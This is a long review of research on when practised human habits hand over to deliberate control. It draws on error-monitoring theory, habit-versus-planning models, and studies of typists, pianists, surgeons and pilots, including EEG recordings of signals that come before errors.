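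The main drawback of error and surprise signals is that they usually come after the action. The commuter turns left into the no-entry street, meets an oncoming car, and gets a very large prediction error. That error can help the commuter get out of the street and avoid the same turn the next morning, but it comes too late to prevent the first one. If the street is empty and the commuter never sees the sign, the trip goes as well as expected and there is no error to learn from. Surprise also doesn't show whether control would help, since an unexpected reward may call for no change in behavior.

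### The expected value of control

Even a reliable warning does not settle whether deliberate control is worth the effort. People tend to avoid demanding tasks, and will sometimes give up a reward to do so. Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, therefore treat the use of control as a decision about costs and benefits:

EVC(signal, state) = Σᵢ Pr(outcomeᵢ | signal, state) × Value(outcomeᵢ) − Cost(signal)

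The signal specifies what to control and how strongly, for instance "name the colour, with moderate effort". The state includes the surroundings and internal conditions such as motivation. The formula multiplies each possible outcome's probability by its value, adds the products, and subtracts the cost of the control signal, which rises with the signal's strength. An outcome's value includes the immediate reward and future rewards, which count for less the further away they are.

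Shenhav and colleagues propose that the dorsal anterior cingulate, the upper part of the region, estimates this quantity for each available control signal and selects the one with the highest value. Other areas, especially the lateral prefrontal cortex, then carry out the choice. In their model, the anterior cingulate both monitors the situation and sets how much control to use.

Suppose a correct response earns a reward of 10 and an error earns nothing. Control costs 1 and gives the correct response 98% of the time, so its expected value is 9.8 − 1 = 8.8. Habit costs nothing. If habit is correct 95% of the time, its expected value is 9.5, so control should stay off even though it is more accurate. If habit is correct only 60% of the time, its expected value is 6, so control should come on. The switch should happen when the accuracy of habit drops below 88%.

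But the system must detect that habit's accuracy has dropped to 60%. If habit has been correct 95% of the time for years and nothing signals that this morning is different, the system will still estimate the benefit of control at 0.3. At the no-entry street, it will then conclude that control is not worth the effort. That conclusion follows from the estimate, but the estimate is wrong.

Shenhav and colleagues recognise that their theory needs this information from elsewhere. In their account, a control signal stays in place until monitoring detects a change in the situation. They list conflict, slow responses, errors, negative feedback and pain as signs that the strength of control may need adjusting. An instruction or a sudden threat may show that the person should switch to another task. Their formula therefore largely complements accounts based on conflict, error and surprise, because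 it describes how to decide what to do about those signals.

On this account, a reserve might also stay idle for two reasons even when the person knows that habit has become unreliable. First, the stakes may be low. If the reward in the example were 2 instead of 10, control would add only 0.76 even with habit correct 60% of the time, which is still less than its cost. Second, control may not help much. If deliberate control were correct only 65% of the time on the unfamiliar problem, it would add 0.5 at the original reward of 10, which is also less than its cost. An experimenter who sees a person carry on out of habit therefore can't conclude from this alone that the person failed to notice the change.

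### Uncertainty about habits and plans

Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed in 2005 that the brain chooses between habit and planning by comparing how uncertain they are. This choice is called arbitration. The habit system stores a value for each action in each situation, learned from past rewards. It is quick to use but slow to change. The planning system uses a model of the world to work out step by step where an action will lead. Each system estimates how uncertain its values are, and the one with less uncertainty controls the next action.

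Early in training, planning has the advantage because it makes better use of limited experience. With long practice, the habit system's estimates become more certain. The planning system cannot improve as much, because looking many steps ahead introduces its own errors. Control therefore passes gradually to habit.

The theory explains a well-known result with rats. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenters then make the food unpleasant by pairing it with illness. When the rat next gets access to the lever, which no longer delivers food, it presses much less if its training was moderate but tends to keep pressing if its training was very long. By planning, the rat can work out that the lever leads to food it no longer wants, but the stored value of pressing does not change until the rat has pressed the lever and found the result disappointing.

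The overtrained rat also shows the limits of uncertainty as a signal, because its habit is wrong even though its uncertainty is very low. In the commuter's case, with invented numbers, the uncertainty at the usual junction might be 0.2 for habit and 0.5 for planning, so habit controls the turn. At an unknown junction in a strange city, habit might have an uncertainty of 3, and planning would take over before the driver had made any mistake. At the no-entry street, habit's uncertainty stays at 0.2 if the driver's brain treats the junction as the usual one, but if it treats the sign as a new situation, the uncertainty rises and the driver starts to plan.

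This arrangement may not be a reserve at all. Comparing the two systems requires an estimate from the planner, so the planner has to do at least some work even on familiar inputs. A system that monitored only the uncertainty of its habits, and called on the planner when that uncertainty passed some threshold, would come closer to a reserve, but it would call on the planner without an estimate of whether the planner could do any better.

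### Combining surprise, value and control

Much of the dispute between these accounts is about what the dorsal anterior cingulate does. Vriens and colleagues argue that no existing account covers all the findings. Some studies find activity there when people prepare for mental effort without any surprising event, which fits the expected value of control theory but is hard to explain as a response to surprise. Other studies find that the region tracks surprise as people learn from rewards, which the expected value of control theory was not designed to explain.

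The researchers propose a simulated agent called the Reinforcement Meta-Learner. It learns from reward which actions to take, and also learns how much control to apply, which they call "boost". Boost acts through two simulated groups of cells in the brainstem. One releases dopamine, which strengthens the effect of rewards, and the other releases noradrenaline, which makes effortful actions more likely and improves information processing elsewhere. Because boost carries a penalty, the agent has to learn when to use it. The simulated activity of the medial frontal cortex combines the value of the decision, the surprise that follows it and the level of boost.

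Vriens and colleagues compared the agent with brain imaging results from three tasks, using the same settings as in their earlier papers, and it reproduced the pattern of brain activity in all three. In a choice between two pictures under time pressure, boost reduced the amount of evidence the agent needed before responding. In a memory task, boost helped it keep a set of words in memory. In a foraging task, where the agent could accept the current offer or look for something better, boost weakened its built-in bias towards accepting, which is similar to the one people show. Of the three effects, this is the closest to overriding a habit.

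This is good evidence that one region could carry several signals at once, so researchers need not choose surprise, value or control as its single function. The model does less to solve the detection problem, because the agent learns from experience how much boost is worthwhile in each situation and has no such experience in a new one. Its surprise signal also depends on feedback, which comes after the choice. In the task with pictures, the agent had already learned what each picture was worth in a separate training session. Each task also required its own add-on module, such as a small network for remembering words, so only the part that regulates effort is general.

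None of the signals in these models would reliably stop the commuter from turning into the no-entry street. Conflict is zero because only one response is active. There is no impasse unless a rule tests for the sign, and the expected value of control is low as long as the habit's estimated reliability is high. Errors and surprising outcomes come after the turn. Uncertainty is the best candidate for a warning before the turn, provided it rises when a situation differs from past experience. Another candidate is surprise at the scene itself, rather than at an action's result, since the driver could notice a sign that was not there the day before. Both require the driver to perceive the sign and remember what the junction normally looks like.

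Detectors of unfamiliarity would also produce false alarms. A new shop front on the corner may be more noticeable than a small road sign, but it doesn't affect which way to turn. A driver who stopped to think about every such change would deliberate for much of the journey, but would miss the sign by ignoring all but the largest changes. A detector therefore needs a way to judge whether a change affects the action. A rough check might be enough, such as whether the usual turn is still possible, but it would have to run often, even on mornings when nothing important has changed.

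## Behaviour of skilled people in the laboratory and at work

If the brain uses any of the signals described above, practised people should behave differently after the signal occurs. Mistakes are convenient for testing this because a computer can record exactly when each one happened and how fast the person responded afterwards.

### Slowing after errors

If people slow down after an error out of caution, as Botvinick and colleagues propose, their next response should also be more accurate, but most experiments show only the slowing. Notebaert, Houtman and colleagues (2009), in *Post-error slowing*, proposed that errors slow people down because errors are rare. In their orienting account, any unexpected event briefly draws attention away from the task, and the person then needs time to return to it.

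The two explanations make different predictions when errors are common. Notebaert and colleagues asked 16 students to press one of four buttons depending on the colour of a square, and told them after each response whether it was right. A program kept adjusting the brightness of the squares to hold accuracy near 75%, 55% or 35%. At 75%, students responded 25 milliseconds more slowly after an error than after a correct response. At the middle level, there was no difference. At the lowest level, where actual accuracy was 40%, they responded about 50 milliseconds more slowly after a correct response than after an error. People have no obvious reason to be more careful after a correct response, so added caution can't explain this reversal.

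In a second experiment, another 16 students heard one of two meaningless tones after each response. One tone followed 75% of responses and the other followed 25%. Students were 9 milliseconds slower after the rare tone. After their own errors, which were also rare, they were 25 milliseconds slower and no more accurate. The rare tone therefore produced about a third as much slowing as an error. The extra slowing after errors could be caution, but it could also be stronger distraction, since an error matters more to the person than a tone does.

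These results fit the idea that the brain responds to surprising outcomes, good or bad. They also show that this response need not improve control, because on this account surprise takes attention away from the task.

The students in the first experiment had only 130 practice trials, so the task was hardly automatic. In *Dynamic Sensorimotor Planning during Long-Term Sequence Learning*, Verstynen, Phillips and colleagues (2012) trained 23 people for ten days. On each trial, one of eight boxes turned green and the person pressed the matching key as fast as possible. In most blocks the boxes followed a fixed sequence of 32 items, which people typically began to notice after about five days. By the second week they pressed the right key 93 to 95% of the time. Each day ended with one block in random order and one with the trained sequence.

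The effect of an error grew over the two weeks. By the end, one wrong press could delay up to four later presses in the trained sequence, while random blocks with the same keys and fingers showed no such pattern. An error may bring back deliberate control for a few presses, which would disrupt only a skill that practice had made automatic enough. But practice had also linked the presses together, so that the speed of one predicted the speed of the next seven or so. An error might break up a linked group, so that the person has to produce the rest one press at a time. Verstynen and colleagues favour this second explanation but say that they cannot rule out error monitoring. Orienting to rare events could also contribute, because errors in the sequence became rarer as people improved. The researchers did not add a second task to check whether the sequence had become automatic.

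Accuracy after an error helps show whether people slow down out of caution or because the error disrupted them. *Post-error slowing in sequential action* (Ruitenberg, Abrahamse and colleagues, 2014) reanalysed data from 72 people in three age groups who had practised one sequence of three key presses and another of six, 144 times each. An error ended the sequence, and the next one began 1.5 seconds later. In the shorter sequence, people averaged 688 milliseconds per key after an error and 597 milliseconds otherwise. In the longer one, an error delayed the first key of the next sequence by 236 milliseconds and each later key by about 76 milliseconds, so the effect lasted through the whole sequence.

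The percentage of three-key sequences that people completed correctly changed differently with age:

| Age group | After a correct sequence | After an error |
|---|---|---|
| 18–28 | 96% | 98% |
| 55–62 | 96% | 97% |
| 75–88, first half of practice | 92% | 80% |
| 75–88, second half of practice | 93% | 92% |

Ruitenberg and colleagues conclude that slowing is at least partly useful in the two younger groups and reflects a loss of processing capacity in the oldest group. The evidence for useful caution is weak, because the gains are only one or two percentage points and young adults averaged about six sequences that followed an error. Slowing in the six-key sequence also shrank with practice, from 146 milliseconds in the first half to 61 in the second, whereas Verstynen and colleagues found that it grew. However, one study measured slowing within a continuous sequence, and the other measured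 it at the start of a new sequence after a pause.

Ruitenberg and colleagues suggest that an error first distracts people and then, if they have time, makes them more careful. Pupil measurements are consistent with a link between the two effects. When someone's pupils widen more after an error, a common sign of orienting, their next response tends to be slower and more likely to be correct.

### Typing

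Typing is a better test of long practice, because many people have done it almost daily for years. It also lets an experimenter separate what people did from what they think they did. In 2010 Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump published experiments in which skilled typists copied words while a program altered the text on the screen. The program corrected some of the typists' mistakes and inserted mistakes into some words they had typed correctly.

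When asked about their errors, the typists relied on what the screen showed. They took credit for words the program had corrected and blame for mistakes it had inserted. Their typing speed, however, depended on the keys they had actually pressed. They slowed down after their own errors, even when the screen hid them, but not after those the program had inserted.

This is strong evidence that some responses to errors are not deliberate. A typist who believes a word was correct has no reason to decide to be careful, yet still slows down. The result also limits the orienting account, because false errors on the screen were rare and unwelcome but did not slow the typists. Orienting could still explain their slowing if the unexpected event was the feel of a wrong keystroke.

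Logan and Crump explain the results with two nested control processes. An outer loop turns thoughts or a text into words and checks the screen. An inner loop turns each word into keystrokes and checks the movements by touch and the sense of position. On this theory, the inner loop can detect a wrong key and slow the next keystroke without involving the outer loop. The slowing would then be part of the typing skill. The inner loop would not be a reserve in this report's sense, because it works during all typing and presumably does nothing for other tasks.

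Typists can detect many errors without seeing them. Rieger and Bart (2016), in *Typing Style and the Use of Different Sources of Information during Typing*, cite an experiment in which typists who could see neither the keyboard nor their copy found and corrected about 60 to 70% of their mistakes. Skilled typists also press wrong keys more lightly than correct ones, which suggests that they begin to detect the error before finishing the keystroke.

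Rieger and Bart asked 293 people how much attention they paid to the screen, the keyboard, their fingers and the feel of typing. The 132 who typed with all ten fingers reported paying no more attention to feel during ordinary typing than people with their own typing styles, but said they used it more to detect errors. Rieger and Bart infer that people may process touch largely outside conscious control until something goes wrong, which resembles holding attention in reserve. However, the evidence comes from self-ratings on a five-point scale, and Logan and Crump's typists were wrong about their own errors even immediately after making them.

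In *Errors in Imagined and Executed Typing*, Dahm and Rieger (2019) asked people to copy magazine texts, stop whenever they noticed a mistake, and explain how they had noticed it. The 25 ten-finger typists reported about half as many errors with the screen covered as with it visible. When they could see the screen, they said they noticed most errors by looking at it or by feeling the movement. They much less often described a sense that something was wrong that they couldn't explain. The instruction to stop and report probably made them monitor their typing more closely than usual.

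Asking people to report errors can slow them down. Tom Stafford (2014) points out that earlier studies asked people to signal mistakes with an unpractised response, so researchers could not separate the effect of the error from the effect of the unfamiliar response. Typists already have a highly practised response to errors, which is to press the backspace key. Stafford also argues that typing is not clearly automatic or controlled, because it is fast and takes little effort, as habits do, but is also flexible and serves the typist's current goal.

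### When there is little time to prepare

Psychologists have found it hard to produce habits in the laboratory. People can practise a response for days and then switch to a new one with little trouble. Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues (2019), in *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*, suspected that people had formed habits but were replacing the habitual response before they acted.

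Twenty-two people learned which of four keys to press for each of four Phoenician letters. In one condition they practised for four days (4,000 trials), and in the other only until they knew the letters. The researchers then swapped the correct keys for two letters and let people learn the new arrangement at their own pace. This took an average of 44 trials after four days of practice and 40 after minimal practice. The difference was small enough to be chance, so by this measure four days of practice had produced no habit.

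The next test controlled how long people had to prepare. They heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key exactly on the fourth. The letter appeared between 0 and 1,200 milliseconds before that tone. With less than about 300 milliseconds, people could only guess. With about 300 to 600 milliseconds, those who had practised for four days tended to press the old key, although they had just learned the new one. With more time, they usually pressed the new key.

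To compare the conditions, the researchers measured from the earliest point at which people could respond to the letter at all. In the first 300 milliseconds after that point, the old response was 25 percentage points more common after four days of practice than after minimal practice. In the next 300 milliseconds, the difference was 7 points. A few habitual errors remained even when people had 900 milliseconds or more.

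Hardwick and colleagues explain this with a model in which seeing the letter starts two processes at once. One prepares the habitual response, and the other prepares the response that fits the new rule. The habitual response is ready first, and the new one replaces it once it is ready. People make whichever response is ready when they press. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the habitual response takes 350 milliseconds and the new one takes 500. Someone who presses at 400 milliseconds makes the habitual response, and someone who presses at 600 makes the new one. If further practice cuts the habitual response's time to 300 milliseconds and the new one still takes 500, the period in which a press produces the habitual response grows from 150 milliseconds to 200.

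This is close to what happened when 14 other people practised for 20 days. They made more habitual errors under time pressure than the first group. The new response did not take significantly longer to prepare, so the habit had probably become faster without becoming harder to override. They also made more habitual errors while learning the new arrangement at their own pace. They seem to have kept up the speed that had worked during practice, which left less time to replace the old response.

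The return of control therefore depends on speed as well as detection. A commuter who notices the no-entry sign well before the junction can drive past it, but one who notices it halfway through a fast turn may know the turn is wrong and still complete it. In the laboratory, people avoided the habit mainly by waiting, which an emergency may not allow. A study that gives people plenty of time can miss this failure.

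The experiment provides only limited evidence for a reserve. The participants knew that the rule had changed and had practised the new one, so they did not have to detect anything unfamiliar or work out what to do. In the model, the slower process starts on every trial without needing a signal, but the timing of key presses would look much the same if the brain started it only after detecting that the habit conflicted with the new rule. Key presses alone also can't show whether the correct response was deliberate, since it could come from a newer, weaker habit that takes longer to prepare.

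Later studies mostly support the importance of time. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025), people switched between two sets of learned responses. When they responded within about half a second to a second, those with extensive training were more biased towards the practised set than those with moderate training. The difference had largely disappeared when they took 2.5 to 3 seconds. Long training is therefore unlikely to have simply tired people out or weakened their general ability to control themselves.

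Habits can also slow people down without causing an error. *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026) describes experiments in which people with more training took longer to give a new response correctly. *The neural basis of habit formation measured in goal-directed response switching* (2026) reports that switching responses similarly impaired performance, and that the impairment grew with training when people had little time. Counting only wrong responses would therefore underestimate how hard it is to override a habit.

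Other methods give less consistent results. The classic test for habit is outcome devaluation, in which researchers spoil a reward, as they did with the overtrained rats' food. If the reward is still somewhat attractive, a deliberate choice to pursue it can look like a habit. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (Rafei, Suddell and colleagues, 2026) compared devaluation with Hardwick and colleagues' method of changing the correct response, and the two gave different results. Another standard test weakens the connection between an action and its reward. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) found that this test did not reveal habits after three days of training.

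Researchers also disagree about how habit and deliberate control interact under time pressure. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026) had 60 people learn habitual sequences while pursuing goals that sometimes agreed with the habit and sometimes conflicted with it. Designs like this measure both influences during the same task, so they don't rely on a single test after training.

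### When attention harms a skill

Norman and Shallice predicted that deliberate attention would make a practised action less smooth. Sian Beilock, Thomas Carr and colleagues tested this in 2002 with experienced golfers and footballers. The golfers putted while either listening for a particular tone or attending to their swing and saying "stop" as it finished. They putted less accurately when attending to their swing, even though listening for the tone gave them a second task.

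The footballers dribbled a ball between cones. In one condition, they had to say which side of the foot had just touched the ball when a tone sounded. In the other, they listened for a particular word. Experienced players using their better foot dribbled more slowly when attending to the foot than when listening for the word. Beginners showed the opposite pattern, as did experienced players using their weaker foot. Because attention slowed experienced players only when they used their better foot, its effect depends on how practised the movement is, not only on who performs it.

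*The Left Hand Doesn't Know What the Right Hand Is Doing* (Logan and Crump, 2009) reports a similar effect in skilled typists. Before each word, the researchers cued the typists to type either all the letters or only those that belonged to one hand. Cues about the hands made the typists slower and less accurate. Marking the same letters with colours in another experiment did not disrupt typing, so choosing which letters to type was not the main difficulty. Thinking about hands also impaired typing in an experiment where the typists never had to hold back a keystroke.

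These experiments support the prediction and suggest that more deliberate control will not always help a skilled person who is struggling. A golfer who misses a putt and starts to monitor each part of the stroke may miss the next putt too.

The philosopher Barbara Montero and others have replied that the laboratory tasks are artificial. Experts rarely need to report which side of the foot touched the ball, and they may benefit from attending to other parts of an action. Wayne Christensen, John Sutton and Doris McIlwain argued in 2016 that skilled people often combine automatic movement with deliberate attention to the situation. A mountain biker, for example, might leave balance to habit and think about the line through the next corner. On this view, attention harms performance when it is directed at the wrong level of the action, which fits the typing results well.

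Related research has also become less convincing. Many studies had reported that people move better when they focus on an effect of the movement, such as the path of the golf club, than when they focus on their own body. Brad McKay and colleagues reanalysed these studies in 2024 and found strong signs that researchers had published favourable results more often than unfavourable ones. After they corrected for this, the average benefit to immediate performance was close to zero. Their analysis did not directly test whether experts perform worse when they monitor practised movements, and many of the participants were beginners. But it is a reason to repeat the golf and football experiments with more participants before relying on the size of their effects.

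Even everyday movements may draw on control when they become difficult. In *Task-specific and variability-driven activation of cognitive control processes during motor performance*, Stuhr, Hughes and Stöckel (2018) tested 48 young adults on mental control and one-legged balance. People who were better at stopping a response or switching to a new rule swayed less, and the links were strongest when they stood with their eyes closed, the hardest condition. The pattern did not hold for standing on a soft pad, although that was harder than standing on the floor with eyes open. The study is correlational, so it does not show that people used more control with their eyes closed.

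### Slips, surgery and flying

Laboratory tasks make errors common and short delays easy to measure, but they reveal little about how often control fails in ordinary life. In the late 1970s the psychologist James Reason asked 35 volunteers to keep a diary of their slips for two weeks. They recorded 433, or a little under one per person per day. Many happened during familiar activities, in familiar places, while the person was preoccupied or distracted. In about a fifth of cases, the person had failed to check progress at a critical point, often letting a stronger habit take over. For example, one person went out to get the car and stopped on the way to put on gardening boots and a jacket.

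The diaries support the idea that habit can override intention when attention is elsewhere, but we can't calculate a failure rate from them. People only record slips that they notice and remember, and the diaries don't show how often someone reached the same point, was tempted by the habit and did the right thing. Since people eventually noticed nearly every slip they recorded, control had often returned late rather than not at all.

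In studies published in 2010, Carol-anne Moulton and colleagues interviewed 28 surgeons and observed operations. The surgeons described "slowing down" when an operation became difficult and routine was no longer enough. At one extreme, they stopped operating to think or ask for help. In milder cases, they kept working but removed distractions, by ending a conversation, for example, or concentrated harder. Sometimes they made only a brief adjustment that an observer might not notice.

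Surgeons planned some of these moments before the operation, for example if a scan showed a tumour close to a large blood vessel. At other times, they slowed down in response to something unexpected, such as bleeding or abnormal-looking tissue. Only the unplanned moments meet the condition that a signal computed at the time should recruit the reserve. Arranging for control in advance may well be safer, though, because it does not depend on noticing a problem during the operation.

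The surgeons also described drifting, or continuing routinely when they should have slowed down. Interviews can show that this happens, but they are a poor way to measure how often, because a surgeon who drifts without consequences may never know it, and a bad outcome can make an earlier moment look like an obvious warning. The studies also did not measure whether slowing down improved surgical outcomes.

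Stephen Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams ran a more direct test in 2013 with 18 airline pilots who flew the Boeing 747-400. Airlines train pilots repeatedly for emergencies such as an engine failure during take-off, a sudden change in wind near the ground, and a stall, in which the wings lose much of their lift. The training often presents these events predictably. In a flight simulator, the researchers presented each emergency both in its familiar form and unexpectedly, as it might occur on a real flight.

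The pilots handled the familiar versions well and in much the same way. When the same emergencies came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly between pilots. They already knew how to deal with each emergency, so some of their skill seems to have depended on cues from the training session, including knowing that a particular emergency was about to happen.

Annemarie Landman and colleagues found a similar problem in 2017 with 20 airline pilots, who had more difficulty following the stall recovery procedure when the stall surprised them than when they expected it. Both studies used small samples and simulators. Pilots in a simulator know that they are safe and that someone is testing them, so they could perform either better or worse in a real emergency.

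A pilot who responds badly to an unexpected stall may not have recognised it, in which case nothing triggered a return to deliberate control. Another may have noticed that something was wrong but reasoned too slowly to act in time. A third may have reasoned quickly but reached the wrong conclusion, or been too startled to reason well. The aircraft could move in much the same way in all these cases, but better warnings would help the first pilot, more time would help the second, and the third might need different training.

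## Electrical brain recordings around errors in skilled performers

Electrodes on the scalp can help show whether a pilot's brain registered a problem, which a slow or mistaken response does not reveal. They pick up changes in the brain's electrical activity within thousandths of a second. It is hard to tell where in the brain those changes arise, because the skull and other tissue blur the voltages and different sources can produce the same pattern on the scalp. Researchers usually align many recordings to one kind of event, such as a key press, and average them so that unrelated activity largely cancels out.

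### Before a wrong note

A digital piano records the time and speed of every key press, so researchers can match each mistake to the brain activity around it. Maidhof, Rieger and colleagues (2009), in *Nobody Is Perfect*, tested ten students from the music conservatory in Leipzig with an average of 15.5 years of piano training. The students played scales and similar patterns from memory with both hands, an octave apart. They wore blindfolds, which made the task harder and kept them from seeing their mistakes.

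The researchers analysed errors in which one hand hit a wrong key while the other hit the right one, after at least a second of correct playing. The scales produced only about nine of these per student, so the results come from the other patterns, with an average of 62 errors and 682 correct key presses each. The voltage over the middle of the scalp was more negative before wrong notes than before right ones. This difference, called the pre-error negativity, was largest about 100 milliseconds before the note sounded, so hearing the mistake can't have caused it.

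The students' playing also changed before a mistake. The average gap before a wrong note was 407 milliseconds, compared with 367 between correct notes. The other hand was late by almost as much, which kept the two hands together. But only the hand making the mistake pressed more gently, at 59 on the piano's 0-to-127 scale, compared with 64 for ordinary correct notes.

Maidhof and colleagues explain this by prediction. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also keeps a copy, which it can use to predict how the movement will feel and sound. If the prediction does not match the intended note, an error signal can slow and soften the keystroke, even if the signal comes too late to stop it.

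They also argue against several alternatives. A student who had remembered the wrong note should have played it with both hands, because both hands had the same part. If the negativity came from the movement command itself, it should have depended on which hand made the mistake. It did not, but only seven students made enough errors with each hand to test this. A lapse of attention should have shown up earlier and made the voltage less negative. The gentler key press is weaker evidence of detection, because a wrong movement that the brain activated only weakly might be gentle from the start.

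The timing of the signal varies with how fast people play. In *Error monitoring in musicians*, Maidhof (2013) reports that it came about 150 to 80 milliseconds before a wrong note when the notes were around 360 milliseconds apart, and about 70 to 20 milliseconds before when they were around 125 milliseconds apart. Slower playing may allow the brain to prepare and check each keystroke earlier. The shift could also be an artefact, because the brain's response to one note overlaps with its preparation for the next, and the time between notes affects how the two add up. In one of the fast-playing studies, María Herrojo Ruiz and colleagues used a method for separating overlapping responses and still found the signal. They also found it when the pianists played without sound.

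Overlap also complicates the comparison between wrong and right notes, since wrong notes follow longer gaps. *Predictive error detection in pianists* (Maidhof, Pitkäniemi and Tervaniemi, 2013) compared each pianist's wrong notes with correct notes that followed gaps of the same length, to within 5 milliseconds. The researchers tested 19 pianists but analysed only ten, mainly because six had played too slowly. Voltage was again more negative about 50 milliseconds before wrong notes than before correct notes as a whole. The difference was similar when wrong notes were compared with the matched notes, but it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.058). A real effect could easily give this result with only ten people, but differences in tempo may still explain part of the original finding.

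Correct notes just before a mistake had a similar negativity, so the signal can't simply mean that the finger is on the wrong key. It may reflect trouble in planning or carrying out the sequence that has not yet produced a wrong note. But these notes were also slightly late, and the researchers compared them with correct notes in general, so tempo could have contributed here too.

Cameras that tracked the pianists' fingers showed that the delay before a wrong note arose while the key was being pressed. The finger reached the key at about the normal time, but the note sounded about 60 milliseconds after touch instead of 51. The feel of the key might therefore help the brain recognise a mistake. The brain recordings contained a small negative voltage about 40 milliseconds after the finger touched a wrong key, but two random sets of correct notes also differed at that point, so this evidence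 is very tentative.

### Wrong notes and extra notes

These experiments counted only one kind of mistake, a wrong note in place of the right one. *Not all errors are alike* (Paas, Novembre and colleagues, 2021) also examined extra notes inserted between two correct ones. The researchers recorded 48 skilled pianists who played memorised right-hand pieces in pairs, from separate booths. The partners played either the same notes or an octave apart. The researchers expected the pianists to confuse their own mistakes with their partner's when the notes were the same, but playing the same notes made no reliable difference.

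The kind of mistake made a large difference. Twenty-seven pianists contributed errors to this comparison:

| | Wrong note | Extra note |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 986 | 902 |
| Note before the error | About on time | Late |
| Note after the error | Late | Early |
| Did the player correct it? | No | Yes |
| Negative voltage | 80 to 25 ms before the error | 30 to 90 ms after the error |

Extra notes were nearly always on a key next to one of the correct notes. On average they came 28 milliseconds after the previous note, and the right note followed 123 milliseconds later. Together, the two gaps were slightly shorter than the normal 164 milliseconds, so the player corrected the mistake without losing time.

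An extra note may be a slip of the finger while the player follows a correct plan, in which case the right movement is already prepared and the player has nothing to decide. A wrong note is more likely to come from a faulty plan. One kind of mistake led to a fast correction and the other to a delay, and the brain responses came at different times, so errors do not all trigger control in the same way.

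Paas and colleagues doubt that the early negativity reflects detection. If the brain had detected wrong notes in advance, they argue, the pianists should have been more likely to correct them, yet these were the mistakes they left uncorrected. The negativity may instead reflect the breakdown that leads to the mistake. Their argument is not decisive, because 80 milliseconds may be too short to stop a moving finger, and the pianists had instructions to stay together and keep playing after mistakes. Going back to replace a wrong note would have put them out of time.

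There are also reasons for caution about the recordings. Half of the 27 pianists played 13 or fewer wrong notes, so their averages rest on few errors. The early negativity was strongest towards the back and right of the head, whereas the solo studies had found it nearer the front and centre. Paas and colleagues suggest this is because their pianists could see their hands.

The pianists' brains also responded to their partners' mistakes. When one pianist played an extra note, the partner's recording showed a negative voltage 250 to 340 milliseconds later, but the partner's timing did not change.

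### From detection to control

If the pre-error negativity reflects error detection, monitoring continues while a practised skill runs automatically. That would fit Shallice's separation of checking from biasing, but a signal before a mistake does not show that deliberate control followed.

The speed of the changes suggests that deliberate control often did not cause them. The people tested by Hardwick and colleagues needed several hundred milliseconds after seeing a letter to reliably replace a habitual response. A signal from inside the brain may act faster than a letter on a screen, but 100 milliseconds still leaves little time to deliberate. The slower, gentler key press could be an adjustment within the skill itself, like the slowing that Logan and Crump found in typists who did not know they had made a mistake.

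Maidhof describes stronger evidence that some form of control followed. In 2011 Herrojo Ruiz and colleagues examined rhythms in pianists' brain recordings. About 100 milliseconds before a wrong note, activity became more synchronised between an electrode over the medial frontal cortex and one over the lateral prefrontal cortex. When synchrony was greater, pianists played the wrong note more softly and slowed less beforehand. This fits the theory that the medial region detects a problem and the lateral region adjusts performance. But the finding is only a correlation, and the electrodes can't confirm that the activity came from those regions. Pianists may also soften a note without doing so deliberately.

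Cheyne, Ferrari and Cheyne (2012), in *Intended actions and unexpected outcomes*, studied what happens when people successfully replace a default response. They used magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. It times activity as finely as scalp electrodes do and usually locates it better. Twelve people saw a new digit every 1.15 seconds and pressed the same key for every digit except "3", which required a different finger or the other hand. A fifth of the digits were "3", and people failed to switch responses on nearly 30% of those.

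A slow rhythm of 4 to 8 cycles per second grew stronger in the right frontal lobe before correct switches. It began after the digit appeared and peaked about 100 milliseconds before the key press. Little or none of it occurred before default responses. This activity resembles a reserve in that it was low on routine trials and began in response to the current situation. But the experiment tested only one kind of task, and the participants already knew exactly what a "3" required. It also did not test whether blocking the activity would prevent the switch.

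The rhythm began later and was weaker before the fastest correct switches, which Cheyne and colleagues suggest were more automatic. A simpler explanation may be that fast responses leave less time for the rhythm to build up between the digit and the key press.

Motor cortex activity suggested that people were preparing to respond about 600 milliseconds before the key press, when the digit had not yet appeared. In the two-handed version, they seemed to prepare both hands before correct switches, but to prepare the less-used hand later and more weakly before mistakes. A successful switch may depend partly on keeping the alternative response ready.

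The researchers also found a brief peak of activity in the region of the anterior cingulate about 90 milliseconds after a mistake. People did not slow down significantly on the next digit. The duet partners also showed a brain response to mistakes without a measurable change in timing.

### Whether musical practice changes monitoring in general

Years of practice might improve error monitoring only for the practised skill, or for other tasks too. *Improved effectiveness of performance monitoring in amateur instrumental musicians* (Jentzsch, Mkrtchian and Kansal, 2014) compared 36 young adults in four groups, from those with less than 200 hours of lifetime practice on an instrument to those with more than 5,000. Neither task involved music. One was a Stroop task with the words "red" and "blue". The other was the Simon task, in which a square or diamond appears on the left or right and the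 person presses a key according to its shape. People are slower when the shape is on the opposite side from the correct key.

People with more practice had a larger error-related negativity and a larger brain response to conflict. They slowed down less after mistakes in the Stroop task, but not in the Simon task. Adjustments after conflicting trials also became smaller with practice. These smaller adjustments contradict the simplest reading of conflict monitoring, in which a stronger signal should lead to a larger adjustment.

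Less slowing after an error does not necessarily mean less control. Across all the groups, people in the Stroop task made more mistakes after an error (9.0%) than after a correct response (5.4%), so the slowing there looks more like disruption than useful caution. In the Simon task they made slightly fewer mistakes after an error (7.4% compared with 8.6%). The more experienced musicians may therefore have slowed less because they recovered from errors more easily, which would help a performer who has to keep playing after a wrong note.

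The experiment can't establish that practice caused the differences. Jentzsch and colleagues tested each person only once, and people who monitor their actions well may be more likely to keep up an instrument. Each group had only eight to ten people, and those with more practice also responded faster overall. The larger brain responses in tasks without music are a reason to suspect a general effect, but to test this convincingly, researchers would need to assign people to music lessons or another activity and measure them before and after.

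A larger error signal does not always go with better performance. In *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* (Curley, Rhodes and colleagues, 2026), 30 young adults watched pairs of lines flash on a screen and pressed a key only for a target that appeared on 10% of trials. They compared the two lines with each other in one version of the task and with a remembered length in the other. The participants were not experts, but they completed 1,600 trials over two days.

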